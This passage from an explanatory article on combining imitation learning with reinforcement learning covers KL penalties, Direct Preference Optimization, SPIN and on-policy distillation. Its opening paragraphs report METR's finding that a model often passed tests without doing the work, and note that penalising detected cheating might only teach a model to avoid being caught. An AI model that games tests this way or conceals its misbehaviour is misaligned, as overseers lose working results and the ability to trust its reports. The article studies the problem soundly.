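METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Passing the tests was a proxy for doing the work, and the model could often pass them without doing it. This is another case of reward hacking. The post doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can influence it. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

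Punishing the cheating would not necessarily remove it, since "no detected cheating" is also a proxy for not cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because OpenAI could detect and report it. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid being caught.

Imitating examples selected by a proxy optimises that proxy less strongly than optimising it directly. SmartGD builds its example set by choosing the best of seven drawings once, which is mild selection, and imitating those drawings doesn't optimise the proxy any further. The generator will still copy any faults in the selected drawings.

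### Combining the two

The simplest combination is to imitate first and optimise afterwards. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives occasionally. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts and gets eight attempts at each question, fewer than one question in a thousand produces a correct answer to learn from. Lin and colleagues' models received hardly any reward until they had been fine-tuned for ten steps on reasoning examples, and Chu and colleagues had to fine-tune first to stabilise the format of the answers.

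Training by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning lets the model start with the imitator's competence and then surpass its examples. But the second stage does not protect qualities that the reward leaves out, so they can deteriorate. Too much imitation also does harm. In Jin and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning could not repair a badly overfitted model.

A penalty for moving away from the imitator partly protects those qualities. In the example with three kinds of drawing, the exact solution with β = 2 raises the true quality from 6.1 to 7.2, but with β = 0.5 the bundled drawings dominate and quality falls to 3.1. The penalty therefore helps only if β is large enough, and finding out how large requires measuring the true quality at least occasionally.

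The penalty also discourages good but unusual answers. A model that always gives an answer the imitator gives once in a million times incurs a penalty of β × ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8β. The penalty preserves the imitator's bad habits as well as its good ones. Developers sometimes decide that the penalty isn't worth these drawbacks, and Lin and colleagues set it to zero.

*Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the penalty but does without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rearranging the exact solution gives

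r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

When we compare two answers to the same question, Z(x) cancels, so the difference in reward depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute. The generator can therefore learn from preference pairs by ordinary supervised training. This is simpler and takes less compute, but it removes the separate judge that helped in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. Over-optimisation also still occurs.

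If there are no preference pairs, a developer can try to learn a reward from the demonstrations. One method, SPIN, does this without a written criterion by treating each example as the preferred answer and the model's own output as the rejected one, much as SmartGD's discriminator compares example drawings with generated ones. But Swamy and colleagues show that in its simplest form, SPIN makes the same average update as supervised fine-tuning. The rejected outputs contribute the average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

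T-REX and D-REX do more than this and can exceed the demonstrator, at the risk of optimising the wrong reward.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and the demonstrator scores them. Each score is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator would have given that answer, and the student also gets a bonus for varied answers. The student therefore trains on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, but its only guidance comes from the demonstrator.

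Zhang, Gai and colleagues found that training a student on its own answers, scored by the probability its teacher assigns them, was no better than supervised fine-tuning when the student could represent the teacher. They argue that it helps when the student can't. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem 99% of the time by a long method that the student is too small to learn, and 1% of the time by a short method that it could learn. Only about one in a hundred of the teacher's examples would be useful to the student. If the student generates its own answers, some may use the short method, and the teacher will assign those a far higher probability than nonsense.

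This method works only if the teacher's probabilities are higher for good answers among those the student can produce. The teacher must also be able to assign a probability to any answer, so somebody who has only a folder of drawings that people liked can't use it.

Jiang and colleagues describe several methods that switch between imitation and reward during training. One gives the model the opening of a correct solution to imitate, then rewards it for how well it completes the rest. Another uses reinforcement learning while the model is doing well on a question and returns to imitating examples when it is doing badly. Both help the model learn from questions it never answers correctly, but they need a reward and good examples for the same questions.
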